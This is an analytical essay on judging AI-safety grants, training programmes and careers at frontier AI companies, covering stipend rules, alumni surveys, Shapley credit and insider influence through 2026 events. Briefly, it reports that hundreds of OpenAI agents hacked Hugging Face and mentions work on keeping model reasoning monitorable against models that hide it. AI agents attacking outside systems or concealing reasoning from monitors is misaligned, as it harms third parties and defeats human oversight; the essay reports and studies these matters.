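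The easiest applications to obtain come from a $1 million round in the summer of 2026. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* announced that applications would be mostly public and that grantees would post quarterly updates, so a researcher could later compare promises with progress. However, the round made only 33 grants from 581 applications, which is too few to detect even a large effect reliably. Suppose half the applicants inflated their claims and this doubled their chances. They would win about 22 grants and the others 11, but a gap at least that wide would occur about one time in 13 even if inflation had no effect. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, so the same advantage would show clearly in their endorsements. But the reviewers could see each other's scores, and one commenter warned that they might anchor on early comments or familiar names.

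The Long-Term Future Fund's files would be much more useful. With 159 grants from 825 applications, even a 50 per cent advantage for inflated claims would be detectable, since chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in 100. Many applicants have let the fund share their applications with other funders, but that permission presumably does not cover a study. A researcher would have to ask them again, and those who now regret what they wrote may be the least willing to agree. Future funds could avoid this by adding a checkbox for research consent to the application form. One of the fund's managers suggested a similar checkbox years ago for applicants willing to have a rejected application published.

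## Upskilling and field-building as reasons for grants

An upskilling grant pays almost entirely for indirect impact, because any benefit to AI safety depends on what the trainee does after the grant ends. Bergal and colleagues summarized most of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from January 2022 to April 2023 in one line each, and 28 of those summaries mention upskilling or skilling up. These 28 grants totaled about $800,000, and the fund paid out $12.2 million over the same period. The real total for upskilling was higher, because other grants for courses, tuition and career changes served much the same purpose.

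### Why pay people to learn

AI safety used to have very few entry-level jobs. Caleb Parikh recalled in the same report that when the MATS mentoring programme began, junior researchers had few opportunities to try alignment research, and had sometimes found a mentor through a cold email or a conversation at a conference. Another manager, Thomas Larsen, cited competition for jobs when he explained a $50,000 grant for six months of independent interpretability research. He thought people generally get more done inside an organisation, and he encouraged the applicant to apply to several. But the applicant might well get none of those jobs, and in that case Larsen thought independent research was worth paying for.

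The other argument is that researchers differ enormously in how much they contribute, and funders can't tell who will be good until people have tried. As a made-up example, suppose one in ten applicants would make an excellent researcher. Paying all ten $100,000 a year for three years costs $3 million, while paying each $30,000 for a six-month trial and then funding the best performer for three years at the same salary costs $600,000.

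The trial may pick the wrong person, since six months of study can show that somebody is motivated without showing whether she will have good ideas. But even if it finds the excellent researcher only half the time, the funder pays $1.2 million for each one it finds, well under half the cost of funding everybody. A mediocre trial is therefore worth funding, provided the funder acts on the result and stops paying the other nine.

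An easier test is to look at what applicants have already done. Sempere noticed that grantees with experience of the work they proposed seemed to do significantly better than others. This suggested to him a model in which people start unpaid, show they can do the work, and get paid later. He added that the model has tradeoffs, and an obvious one is that it excludes people who can't afford to start unpaid.

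The case for paying beginners was probably stronger in 2022 than it is now. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which reviews about three years of posts on hiring needs, finds strong pipelines of young technical researchers but a shortage of senior people who could mentor them. If mentors are the bottleneck, one more trained beginner adds less than before. Parikh wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that other funders had also set up high-volume programmes, including for career transitions. The case for paying beginners may still hold in policy and governance, where the same review found less robust routes into the field.

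### Stipends and the 70 per cent rule

The 28 upskilling grants ranged from $1,000 to $110,000, and the monthly rate varied almost as widely as the totals.

| Purpose | Length | Amount | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing personal fit for technical AI safety | 3 months | $1,000 | $333 |
| Moving from academic philosophy to alignment research | 1 year | $60,000 | $5,000 |
| Learning machine learning engineering | 3.5 months | $8,720 | $2,491 |
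| Continuing to learn machine learning for alignment research | 6 months | $55,000 | $9,167 |
| Preparing for a job in the field | 1 year | $110,000 | $9,167 |

Some of the small grants probably covered only part of a person's costs, and living costs vary widely between places, so the range doesn't show that the fund was inconsistent. But donors can't tell from the summaries what the fund got for paying one trainee 27 times as much per month as another.

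The fund commonly used a rule of thumb for new and unproven grantees. A manager estimated what the person would earn for similar work in industry in the same location, and took 70 per cent of that. If the applicant had asked for roughly this amount, the fund paid the requested amount. If not, the manager considered adjusting the grant, and was more willing to lower it than to raise it. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds then reviewed the amount. Parikh wrote that the aim was to let people move into impactful work without huge sacrifices, "while conserving our funding and discouraging grifters".

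Oliver Habryka, who used the same rule, described grifters as people who apply because they expect less supervision than in a job and think they can get away without much visible progress. Someone who could earn $150,000 in industry would get a stipend of $105,000 under the rule, so the grant would attract her only if an easy year were worth more than $45,000 to her. But if industry would pay her only $90,000 and the manager wrongly estimates $150,000, she gains $15,000 by taking the grant. The rule therefore most deters people with good alternatives, including honest applicants with families to support, and least deters people whose prospects the fund has overestimated.

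Managers also applied the 70 per cent figure flexibly. A guest manager wrote that someone with a $300,000 alternative probably wouldn't get 70 per cent of it, while for someone with a $50,000 alternative it could be reasonable to pay all of it or more. This is humane, but it removes the deterrent for people with lower-paid alternatives. But the sacrifice can also be larger than 30 per cent. Habryka thought self-employed people should earn 20 to 40 per cent more than employees, to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. Without that supplement, a 70 per cent stipend is worth only about 50 to 58 per cent of the industry salary.

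MATS has some evidence that trainees would accept lower stipends. It cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour after feedback from alumni, and later reported that alumni had often said they would have come for less than the $4,800 a month it paid in summer 2023. But willingness to work for little can reflect savings as well as commitment. A funder also can't tell from low pay which grantees are idle, and would have to look at what they had learned or done by the end of the grant.

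### When every outcome counts as success

Suppose a funder pays a beginner to spend six months on an interpretability project. If the project works, the funder can point to the result. If it fails, the beginner has still learned how to do research. If she then leaves for another field, she may use her skills to help AI safety some other way. Each of these benefits can be real, but if all three outcomes justify the grant, no outcome can show that it was a mistake.

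About half of the 28 summaries include plans for research or a project as well as upskilling, so the fund could judge those grants by whichever went better. According to a note that the fund's legal team requested, such grants are meant to make people more knowledgeable about issues like AI alignment, get them to change career, or both. The first aim is easy to meet, since finishing a good textbook would be enough.

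The problem remains even when a grant goes well, as with the $40,680 grant to a master's student whose proposed research some managers doubted. According to Zhang and colleagues, he reported several new publications, offers from four of the six PhD programmes he applied to, and an early graduation that saved the fund money. But he already had a perfect undergraduate grade average and had started Stanford's AI alignment group, so he would probably have done well without the grant. By his own account, it let him study and do research instead of taking part-time jobs, so the fund can fairly claim credit for those extra hours but not for his whole career.

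A funder that wants its upskilling rationale to be testable would have to write down an outcome with a date, a comparison group, and a result that it would count as failure. For example, it could predict that at least half of its grantees will hold paid jobs in AI safety a year after their grants end, and that this share will be 20 percentage points higher than among applicants it only just rejected. It would stop making such grants if the difference was under five points. The comparison should include rejected applicants who find money elsewhere, because their outcomes help show how much the funder's own grants were needed.

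Chance alone would produce a 20-point gap less than one time in 100 with 100 people in each group, but about one time in seven with 28 in each. A small fund would therefore have to pool its results with others or wait several years. The funder would also have to decide in advance whether a PhD place, an unpaid project or a job at a frontier AI company counts.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) hired the research company Ipsos to evaluate grants that helped small firms teach their staff AI skills. DSIT's *Evaluation of the Flexible AI Upskilling Fund* (2026) summarises the first phase, which examined how the scheme ran and recorded a baseline. A firm's productivity is easier to measure than a contribution to AI safety, but an AI safety funder could record a baseline just as easily. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* promises funding that is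 "tolerant of failure", but the fund could still decide beforehand what would count as failure.

### What happened to earlier grantees

Sempere's 2021 review is still the fullest public follow-up of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants. The results look fairly good by number of grants but are less clear by amount of money, because the six grants he couldn't judge were larger than average.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
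|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

About 41 per cent of the money went to grants that did at least as well as expected if all six of the unclear grants failed, and 76 per cent if all six succeeded. Sempere was at first inclined to treat a lack of public information as a sign of failure, but after following up on some of the grants, he thought some of those had produced work. He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest.

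Sempere's standard was generous in that a grant could succeed by achieving its stated purpose or, if the plan had changed, something similarly valuable. One field-building grant gave $50,000 to a community hub in Moscow for rationalists and effective altruists. Its organiser reported that the money had kept the hub running until 2020, and that the hub then supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events and over 100 registrations a week. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected, but noted that the case for its impact was much the same as three years earlier. The hub's survival and activity were not evidence that its members had done anything for the long-term future.

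Sempere counted only one upskilling grant among the 23, so his review provides almost no evidence about the much larger number of upskilling grants the fund made later.

In 2023, a reader asked how many recipients of upskilling grants were doing impactful work several years later. The fund replied that it had nothing public yet but was conducting retrospective evaluations that would look at these grants in particular. It wanted outside groups to do most of this evaluation and hoped to have data to share within a few months. Its informal checks suggested that the grants often helped people move quickly into impactful work "in or outside of" the area they had studied. Another grantmaker replied that the success rate would affect how often they recommended this path.

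No such evaluation seems to have appeared before the fund closed in August 2026, and the closing announcement doesn't mention one. Giving What We Can evaluated the fund in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations, but donors who trust the fund's judgement still don't know what became of its trainees. Years earlier, one of the fund's managers had expected to assess past grants when the same people applied again. An assessment at that point can affect whether they get more funding, but this approach misses people who gave up on the field and never reapplied.

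In at least one informal check, someone looked up about 18 recipients of the fund's early-career grants and found at least 14 doing clearly relevant work, but couldn't work out within 20 minutes what the other four were doing. This is better than a sceptic would expect. However, as another commenter objected, people who win such grants are among the most persistent and accomplished applicants, so many might have found relevant work without the money.

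### Alumni figures from training programmes

MATS publishes more about its alumni than most programmes do. It advertises that 80 per cent of those who finished before 2025 work in the field, and that 10 per cent co-founded active start-ups in the area. Its survey in the third quarter of 2025 had 123 respondents, but MATS does not report a response rate. If it invited all of its roughly 450 alumni, about 27 per cent answered. MATS warns that respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and treats their answers as an upper bound on the programme's impact.

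Missing answers can matter a lot. If 90 per cent of those 123 people worked in AI safety but only half of the other alumni did, the share among all alumni would be about 61 per cent. MATS could check by looking up the people who didn't answer, much as Chris Clay looked up alumni for his review of nine fellowships. His method avoids the bias of an opt-in survey, but he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and said he was "eyeballing it a bit".

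Definitions also affect how people interpret the results. When MATS surveyed alumni in 2024, three chose "working/interning on AI capabilities" as their current work. One described the job as "Alignment and pretraining at Anthropic", another was on Anthropic's pretraining team, and the third was in a programme for start-ups intended to improve safety. Clay estimated that about 4.5 per cent of the fellows in his data worked at frontier AI companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. Whether these people count for the programme, against it or not at all depends on the reader's opinion of those companies.

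The larger gap concerns what alumni would have done without MATS. In the 2024 survey, 78 per cent of respondents said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. These are the alumni's own opinions, and "possibly" is true of nearly anything. According to MATS, 24 per cent of scholars in the winter 2023–24 programme said they might otherwise have done independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 per cent mentioned a technology company outside alignment. They could choose several answers, so these groups may overlap. But some were evidently heading for the field already, and MATS presumably helped them make better or faster progress. One alumnus told MATS that the outcome was "somewhat higher" in quality and had come more than six months sooner.

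Whether a programme is worth its cost can depend on whether it causes people to enter a field or only speeds up their entry. The organisers of one AI safety course followed up 342 alumni from 2022 and found 123 of them working roughly full-time in the field, compared with 18 when the course began. Of the 105 additional people, 85 had already wanted to work in AI safety. The other 20 had expressed no interest in such a career when they applied, and the organisers believe most of them would not be in the field otherwise.

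Suppose, with invented assumptions, that each career lasts ten years and the course cost $1 million. If the course gets credit for all 105 people, it produced 1,050 years of work, at roughly $950 a year. If instead it caused 15 of the 20 new careers and brought the other 85 forward by six months each, it produced about 190 years, at roughly $5,200 a year. But if a quarter of the 85 would otherwise have given up on AI safety work, the second total rises to about 390 years. The most useful further research would therefore find out what happened to similar people who wanted to work in AI safety but didn't take the course.

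### Three organisations and one career

Several programmes often help the same person. Suppose a woman takes an introductory course, joins a mentoring programme, and then lives on a grant until she gets a job, and that she would have given up without any one of the three. The people running the course, the mentoring programme and the fund can each truthfully say that her career would not have happened without their help. If all three take full credit, her career is counted three times.

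Something like this may have happened with Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. MATS quotes Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, as saying that it "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". AI Safety Camp, another training programme, has counted six alumni working at Apollo, including the two co-founders. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Hobbhahn about $80,000 in 2022, partly for research and partly to pilot a way of drawing promising people into the field. All three may have been necessary, but a donor who gave each of them full credit would count Apollo three times.

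The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides credit among contributors so that the shares add up to 100 per cent. Each contributor's share is what it adds when it joins those already present, averaged over every order in which the contributors could arrive. If three organisations are all necessary for a result, only the last to arrive adds anything. Each is last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

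The same method also works when the organisations could partly replace each other.

| What her career required | Full counterfactual claims | Sum of claims | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course, mentoring and grant | 100%, 100%, 100% | 300% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Mentoring, plus either the course or the grant | 0%, 100%, 0% | 100% | 17%, 67%, 17% |
| Any one of them | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% | 33%, 33%, 33% |

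The columns of figures are for the course, the mentoring and the grant, in that order. In the bottom row, no organisation made a difference on its own, because either of the others would have been enough. The sum of counterfactual claims can therefore understate the organisations' combined impact as well as overstate it.

Now suppose all three are necessary, her career is worth $300,000 to AI safety, and each organisation would spend $150,000 on her. If each compares its own cost with the whole benefit, all three go ahead and together spend $450,000 to get $300,000. If each counts only its Shapley share of $100,000, none of them starts, which is the right decision. But if the course and the mentoring have already happened, the fund should pay. Its $150,000 now brings the full $300,000, and it would turn down a good grant if it counted only its Shapley share. Full counterfactual impact is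 the right measure when the others' decisions are settled. Shapley shares are more useful for judging the whole arrangement, or for comparing annual reports that all mention the same people.

Shapley shares also depend on which contributors are counted. If the trainee and her employer are also counted as necessary, each of the five gets a fifth. If the mentoring programme instead splits into two organisations and both are necessary, their combined share rises from a third to a half, so a programme could inflate its share without changing its work.

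Sempere took shared credit into account when he reviewed the grant for Robert Miles's videos. He put the cost to the fund at about 7 cents a view, then noted that Miles also had income from supporters and presumably from advertising, which reduced the fund's Shapley value. He thought that even something like 30 cents a view would be cheap. This rough adjustment was enough for his purpose because his conclusion didn't depend on the exact division of credit.

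For careers, a funder could ask people in the field to divide 100 points among the programmes, grants, friends and books that influenced them. The credit for each person's career could then not exceed 100 per cent, and it would be assigned by someone other than the organisations claiming it. However, people would remember recent help better than early help, and might favour organisations they hope to work with again. Their answers would also measure perceived importance, which differs from both counterfactual impact and a Shapley share.

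### Multipliers

Field-builders sometimes argue that their work multiplies, because the people they train go on to train others. If each trainee trains two more people, and each of those does the same, one original trainee leads to 14 others after three rounds. If each person trains only one, the total is three, and if each trains half a person on average, it is less than one. The benefit therefore depends heavily on a number that a funder would mostly have to guess.

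A programme multiplies its effect only through alumni who become able to train others, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that the field is short of these senior researchers. A programme that can name the alumni who now mentor, and report how many people each has trained, has a much stronger case for a multiplier than one that reports only how many people finished.

Multipliers also make it easy to count people twice. MATS describes Hobbhahn as both an alumnus and a mentor. If a programme counted such a mentor's students both as its own alumni and as a result of having trained the mentor, it would count each student twice. People can also be counted twice across programmes. In Clay's data, 21.5 per cent of the fellows had done at least one other fellowship, so adding up the alumni totals of different fellowships would overstate the number of people trained, even if every total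 were accurate.

A multiplier can also increase harm. If a programme trains someone who recruits others into work that makes AI more dangerous, the programme shares responsibility for what those recruits do too. A programme that counts the good done by people its alumni taught should also subtract the harm they do.

### Credit for policy changes

Policy claims have the same difficulty, and full counterfactual credit for them can be unstable. Suppose five organisations each persuade one member of a nine-person committee, and a safety rule passes by five votes to four. Every organisation was necessary, so each can claim the whole rule, and the claims add up to 500 per cent. If a sixth organisation persuades one more member, the rule passes by six to three and no single organisation was necessary. Counterfactual credit then drops to zero for all six, although the first five did the same work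 as before. Their Shapley shares fall only from a fifth to a sixth each.

Credit for actual policy changes is even harder to assign, because nobody knows how the members would have voted otherwise. After the Long-Term Future Fund paid for advice on American regulation of prediction markets, Linch Zhang wrote that even in hindsight he was a bit confused about how happy to be with the grant. He was confused partly because of the apparent success of Kalshi, a prediction market company that was pursuing its own interests with the same regulator. He still thought the grant had been a good decision given what he knew at the time.

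A funder can ask for evidence about particular steps, such as whether an official requested the advice or whether wording from a report ended up in the rule. It can then ask the official which other groups proposed the same thing. If three others did, the grantee may still have helped, but its claim to have caused the change is much weaker.

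## Influence from inside as a reason to join a frontier AI company

The interpretability researcher may not need a grant at all. Suppose a frontier AI company offers her a job with a high salary, shares in the company and far better models to study. She thinks the company is building something dangerous, but she also thinks it would make slightly safer decisions if people like her were there to argue for caution. That could be a good reason to accept, provided that all of the following are true:

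1. The company will build powerful AI whether or not she joins.
2. She will hold, or reach, a position that affects its decisions.
3. She would choose better than whoever would otherwise have the job.
4. Pay, shares and colleagues won't change her judgement.
5. The good she does will outweigh any help she gives to the company's progress or reputation.

Some of these premises are in tension. Competition is the usual reason for thinking the company will go ahead without her, but the stronger the competition, the less room the company has to take her advice. She also has the most leverage if the company would struggle to replace her, and in that case her work probably speeds it up. If it could replace her within a week, she does little harm by joining but also has little power there.

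### Research, steering and warning

A safety-minded employee could do research, steer the company's decisions, or warn outsiders about a danger they can't see. The case for research is the strongest. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, updated August 2024) points out that researchers inside these companies can have better models, more computing power and more information than they would elsewhere. Their work can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. A company is also unlikely to build safety methods invented elsewhere into its models unless somebody inside understands them.

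Critics reply that companies will use the same research to make better products. 80,000 Hours accepts that something like this happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. The technique helped control models and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance.

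Safety research can also start outside frontier AI companies. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni co-led a paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Neither had joined OpenAI yet, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, but their co-authors included leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

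The case for joining a company to steer it is weaker, and 80,000 Hours doesn't rely on it. It thinks wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job there, though it can be a bonus. It also thinks criticism is far more powerful when it comes from a high performer, so an employee who wants influence should spend almost all her working time doing her job well. That advice suits a safety researcher, but an engineer who trains larger models would have to gain her influence by helping to build the models she objects to.

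Elmore (2025) is much blunter in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*. She thinks it made some sense to try to shape these companies when they were small, but that one new employee can't influence a company of 1,000 people that has duties to investors and is racing its rivals. Anthropic had about 1,000 employees in November 2024 and around 5,300 when it filed to go public, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. If every employee had an equal share of influence, each share would have shrunk from 0.1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. Some employees have far more than an equal share, but a new one should have a reason to expect to be among them.

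Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that Elmore's advice was at minimum overstated and didn't match his impression of what happens to people who take these jobs. He argued that working at a company can give someone a better platform. For example, he thought a recent Google DeepMind paper on safety and security would have had much less effect on public discussion if an unaffiliated group had written it. Elmore considered such papers toothless and assumed they weren't guiding Google's strategy. Both could be right, since a paper can affect public discussion without changing what the company does.

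Another commenter, Jason, suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence other people more than other people influence them. That can't be true of everyone, because within any group the total influence members exert on each other equals the total they receive. At a company where a few leaders influence thousands of staff, most employees are probably influenced more than they influence others.

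To warn outsiders, an employee needs access to the relevant information, which companies may restrict to senior staff, and evidence clear enough to convince people who can't see the rest of that information. She can probably do it only once, since the company is unlikely to keep trusting her with secrets, so she may wait for better evidence until it is too late. Outsiders are beginning to get some of the same access. In autumn 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, "employee-like access" to its systems and offices. One more employee who is ready to raise the alarm therefore adds less than before, except on subjects the agreement excludes, such as the design of the models.

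Success at one of these activities is poor evidence of success at another. A good paper shows that an employee can do research, but not that executives consult her about releases. If she resigns and her warning makes headlines, she has shown that she can warn people, but her resignation suggests that she had little influence on the company's decisions from inside.

### If somebody else had taken the job

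Replaceability is the idea that an employee's impact depends on what the company's next choice would have done in her place. An engineer may use it in opposite ways, believing that her work on more capable models does no harm because someone else would have done it anyway, and that her caution does good because someone else wouldn't have been cautious. Both beliefs are true if the next choice is an equally good engineer who worries less about catastrophes. They are less likely to be true on a safety team, where everyone on the shortlist may share her worry.

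80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is a weak excuse for harmful work. A job offer is some evidence that the person who gets it is better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that frontier AI companies can't find all the talent they want, so an extra employee probably increases the total amount of work instead of displacing someone. By the same reasoning, an employee deserves more credit if the work is good.

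She also has to consider where everyone else would go. As an invented example, suppose she would produce 10 units of safety benefit a year at the company or 5 at a nonprofit, and the runner-up would produce 8 at the company or 4 at the nonprofit.

| | Company job | Nonprofit job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She joins, and the runner-up goes to the nonprofit | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| She joins, and the runner-up leaves the field | 10 | 0 | 10 |
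| She declines, and the runner-up joins | 8 | 5 | 13 |

If she joins and the runner-up goes to the nonprofit, she adds 1 unit. If the runner-up leaves the field instead and nobody else takes the nonprofit job, the field loses 3 units. If the nonprofit had no money to hire anyone, joining would add 2 units. Whether she should take the job therefore depends partly on whether the field has a greater shortage of people or of paid positions. She could truthfully list 10 units as her own work, but she adds at most 2 in any of these cases.

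An argument about one person may also fail for a group. Jason asked Elmore what would happen if all the effective altruists at these companies left at once, and whether worse people would replace them. She expected almost nothing to change at the companies, and the movement outside to become clearer and more effective. Another commenter was surprised that the companies paid so much for people who weren't helping. Will Aldred answered that they might be helping to build profitable AI without making the companies any more cautious. If so, their high salaries are evidence that they are useful to the companies, but not that they improve safety.

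Employees have power when they act together. In autumn 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, for allegedly being dishonest, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. The staff helped overturn one of the board's most important decisions, but because they used their power to bring Altman back, it didn't act as a check on him.

### What the company gains

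Even an employee with real influence might do more harm than good. One anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argued that the harm is tiny. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person working on AI capabilities would add about one part in 6,000 to the field. The adviser thought a safety-minded person would gain much more by learning the field and reaching a position to shape decisions. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify unethical actions.

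The calculation is also lopsided, because the estimate of harm assumes she will be an average researcher, while the estimate of good assumes she will become a leader. If raising the chance of a safe outcome from 30 to 30.01 per cent would be a great achievement, lowering it by the same amount would be an equally great harm, and nobody can measure either change.

She might instead believe that the company's success is good for the world. 80,000 Hours suggests that a responsible company at the frontier could set an example for its competitors. It thinks Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which set out safety measures for increasingly capable models, influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies. On this view, her work does good even if she never changes a decision. But people can't all be right in believing this about competing companies, and the value of most jobs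 at a company depends much more on its overall direction than the value of safety research does.

Shaya Zarkesh came to doubt the case for influence from inside while working at Anthropic. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives the company a great deal of credit for its safety research and openness, but argues that it also accelerated the AI race, partly by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google. Elmore is more concerned that people stop speaking publicly about the dangers of AI because they have signed agreements, want jobs at these companies, or have friends there. Cotton-Barratt agreed that this could happen, but his impression was that people seeking jobs in AI policy feel such pressure more strongly.

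### Pay, colleagues and the freedom to leave

An employee's opinions may change for good reasons, such as learning from colleagues who know things she doesn't, but they may also change for reasons she would have rejected before she joined. 80,000 Hours points out that companies often reward people for staying, and that some employees stay longer than they think they should. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

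Wealth can also make people more independent. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026), and its listing "minted hundreds of millionaires", according to *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026). An employee has a reason to stay if she would lose shares by leaving, but she can quit more easily once she has shares she can sell. An early employee may therefore be freer to object than a new one with the same opinions, although anyone who keeps her shares still has a reason to want the company to do well.

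Much of the staff's influence probably comes from their freedom to leave. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that public and internal criticism works partly because companies fear their employees will decide the company is the bad guy, which would make it harder to keep and hire people. An employee who will obviously never leave adds little to that fear.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a similar effect in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in a practice once a few candidates have cited it. The story also helps Anthropic recruit. But if he is right, a candidate can influence a company by refusing its offer and explaining why, and that should work on Anthropic too.

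Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and quit about three months before writing the letter, partly because of doubts about the company's effect on the world. Even so, Zarkesh admits to motivated reasoning and to not fully appreciating it until after leaving. Zarkesh suggests the bias comes partly from Anthropic's staff finding it easier to justify pushing ahead if they think badly of their rivals.

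This is a useful warning about how far to trust an insider's assessment of her own judgement. But Zarkesh spent those three months in hundreds of conversations with staff at other companies, people in AI safety and people in the media, and she may have absorbed their views just as easily as those of her former colleagues. Her change of mind shows how much the people around someone affect their views, but not which group had the better judgement.

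### Insiders and outside pressure in 2026

Several events in 2026 offer a rough test of whether employees can steer an AI company from inside. In February, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause its capabilities progress unilaterally under certain conditions. Zarkesh counts this commitment among the safety policies that gave way to competition. Zarkesh also believes that Anthropic selects for altruistic employees, so if such employees could hold any company to its promises, they should have been able to do so there. They may have objected and lost, or agreed that it would be unwise to stop while rivals continued. If they agreed, employees less worried about AI risk would presumably have reached the same result.

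Alexander Turner, whose earlier research the Long-Term Future Fund had supported, tried to change a specific decision while working at Google DeepMind. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) cites reports that he got more than 250 employees to back a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative proposal. He announced his resignation in July because he thought Google's Pentagon deal had no binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance and the use of AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The petition may have encouraged Google to restate this position, but Turner evidently didn't get the binding limits he wanted.

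The campaign to slow AI development looks more successful. Over the summer, staff at major AI developers signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow down so that safety research could keep up. In September, two of their chief executives, Amodei and Altman, endorsed the idea of pacing frontier research.

But other events in between could have led to the endorsements even if nobody had signed the letter. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR published its report on the attack in late August. Days later, Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher shaken by the report, resigned with a widely read warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, and public alarm followed.

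Insiders helped cause that alarm. Korbak, by then at OpenAI, worked with METR on its inquiry and had argued internally that METR needed more access. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that when Coxon resigned, important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. The letter, the report and the resignation were all public, so insiders seem to have influenced the chief executives at least partly by warning outsiders. These events are therefore better evidence for the value of warning outsiders than of quietly steering a company from inside.

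The best-documented attempt to influence a frontier AI company from inside is Balesni's at OpenAI. Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for companies to avoid models that hide more of their reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August he and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He was 27 or younger at the time, so reaching decision-makers doesn't require decades of seniority. Influence from inside may often be this modest, with an employee bringing an outsider's idea to the right person.

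OpenAI fired Balesni, Korbak and their colleague Jasmine Wang on 1 October (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*). The company said they had violated policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders. Korbak says colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties.

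The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI's research leaders have since agreed that keeping frontier models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI. The fired researchers may have helped bring about that agreement, and so may Greenblatt. Someone who expects to gain influence over many years should allow for the chance of losing the job first, which may be highest for people who work closely with outsiders.

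Outside pressure had a clearer effect on a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. According to Wiblin, the bill would have let the federal government halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary took a detailed case to a single court, and each order would have expired after 45 days. It would also have overridden much of the states' AI regulation. After heavy criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part about state law. Employees may have pushed for this too, but Wiblin thinks the secrecy had made it very hard for anyone inside or outside the company to object earlier.

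Anthropic's announcement of 30 November gives the influence argument more support. Amodei said the company had delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted better security and alignment first, and that no incident had prompted the delay. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities to safety and security work and that more than 100 other employees would follow, though smaller-scale research continued.

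Some employees had wanted something like this delay. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays an Axios report that researchers and executives at the two companies were divided, and that some researchers had called for a pause in training. But Anthropic had other reasons to look responsible. It had been a public company for 11 days, and the essay announcing the delay also argued for federal legislation. Amodei is a safety-minded insider, and if his account is accurate, the delay is good evidence that it matters who runs an AI company, but much weaker evidence about what one of his 5,300 employees can do.

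Besides Turner and Coxon, those who resigned that year included Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, and David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) covers Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's reliance on trial and error. Pay and colleagues evidently don't stop everyone from speaking out. But people whose judgement the job had changed would have stayed, as would those quietly making a difference, so the resignations can't show how common either group is.

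### Why the claim needs checking

Doing good often requires a sacrifice, and making it is some evidence of sincerity. Under the Long-Term Future Fund's usual rule, for example, a new grantee accepted about 30 per cent less than she could earn in industry. But someone who joins a frontier AI company to help prevent a catastrophe from inside is often taking the best-paid job on offer. Someone who wants to get rich could take the same job and give the same explanation, so the choice is almost no evidence of motive.

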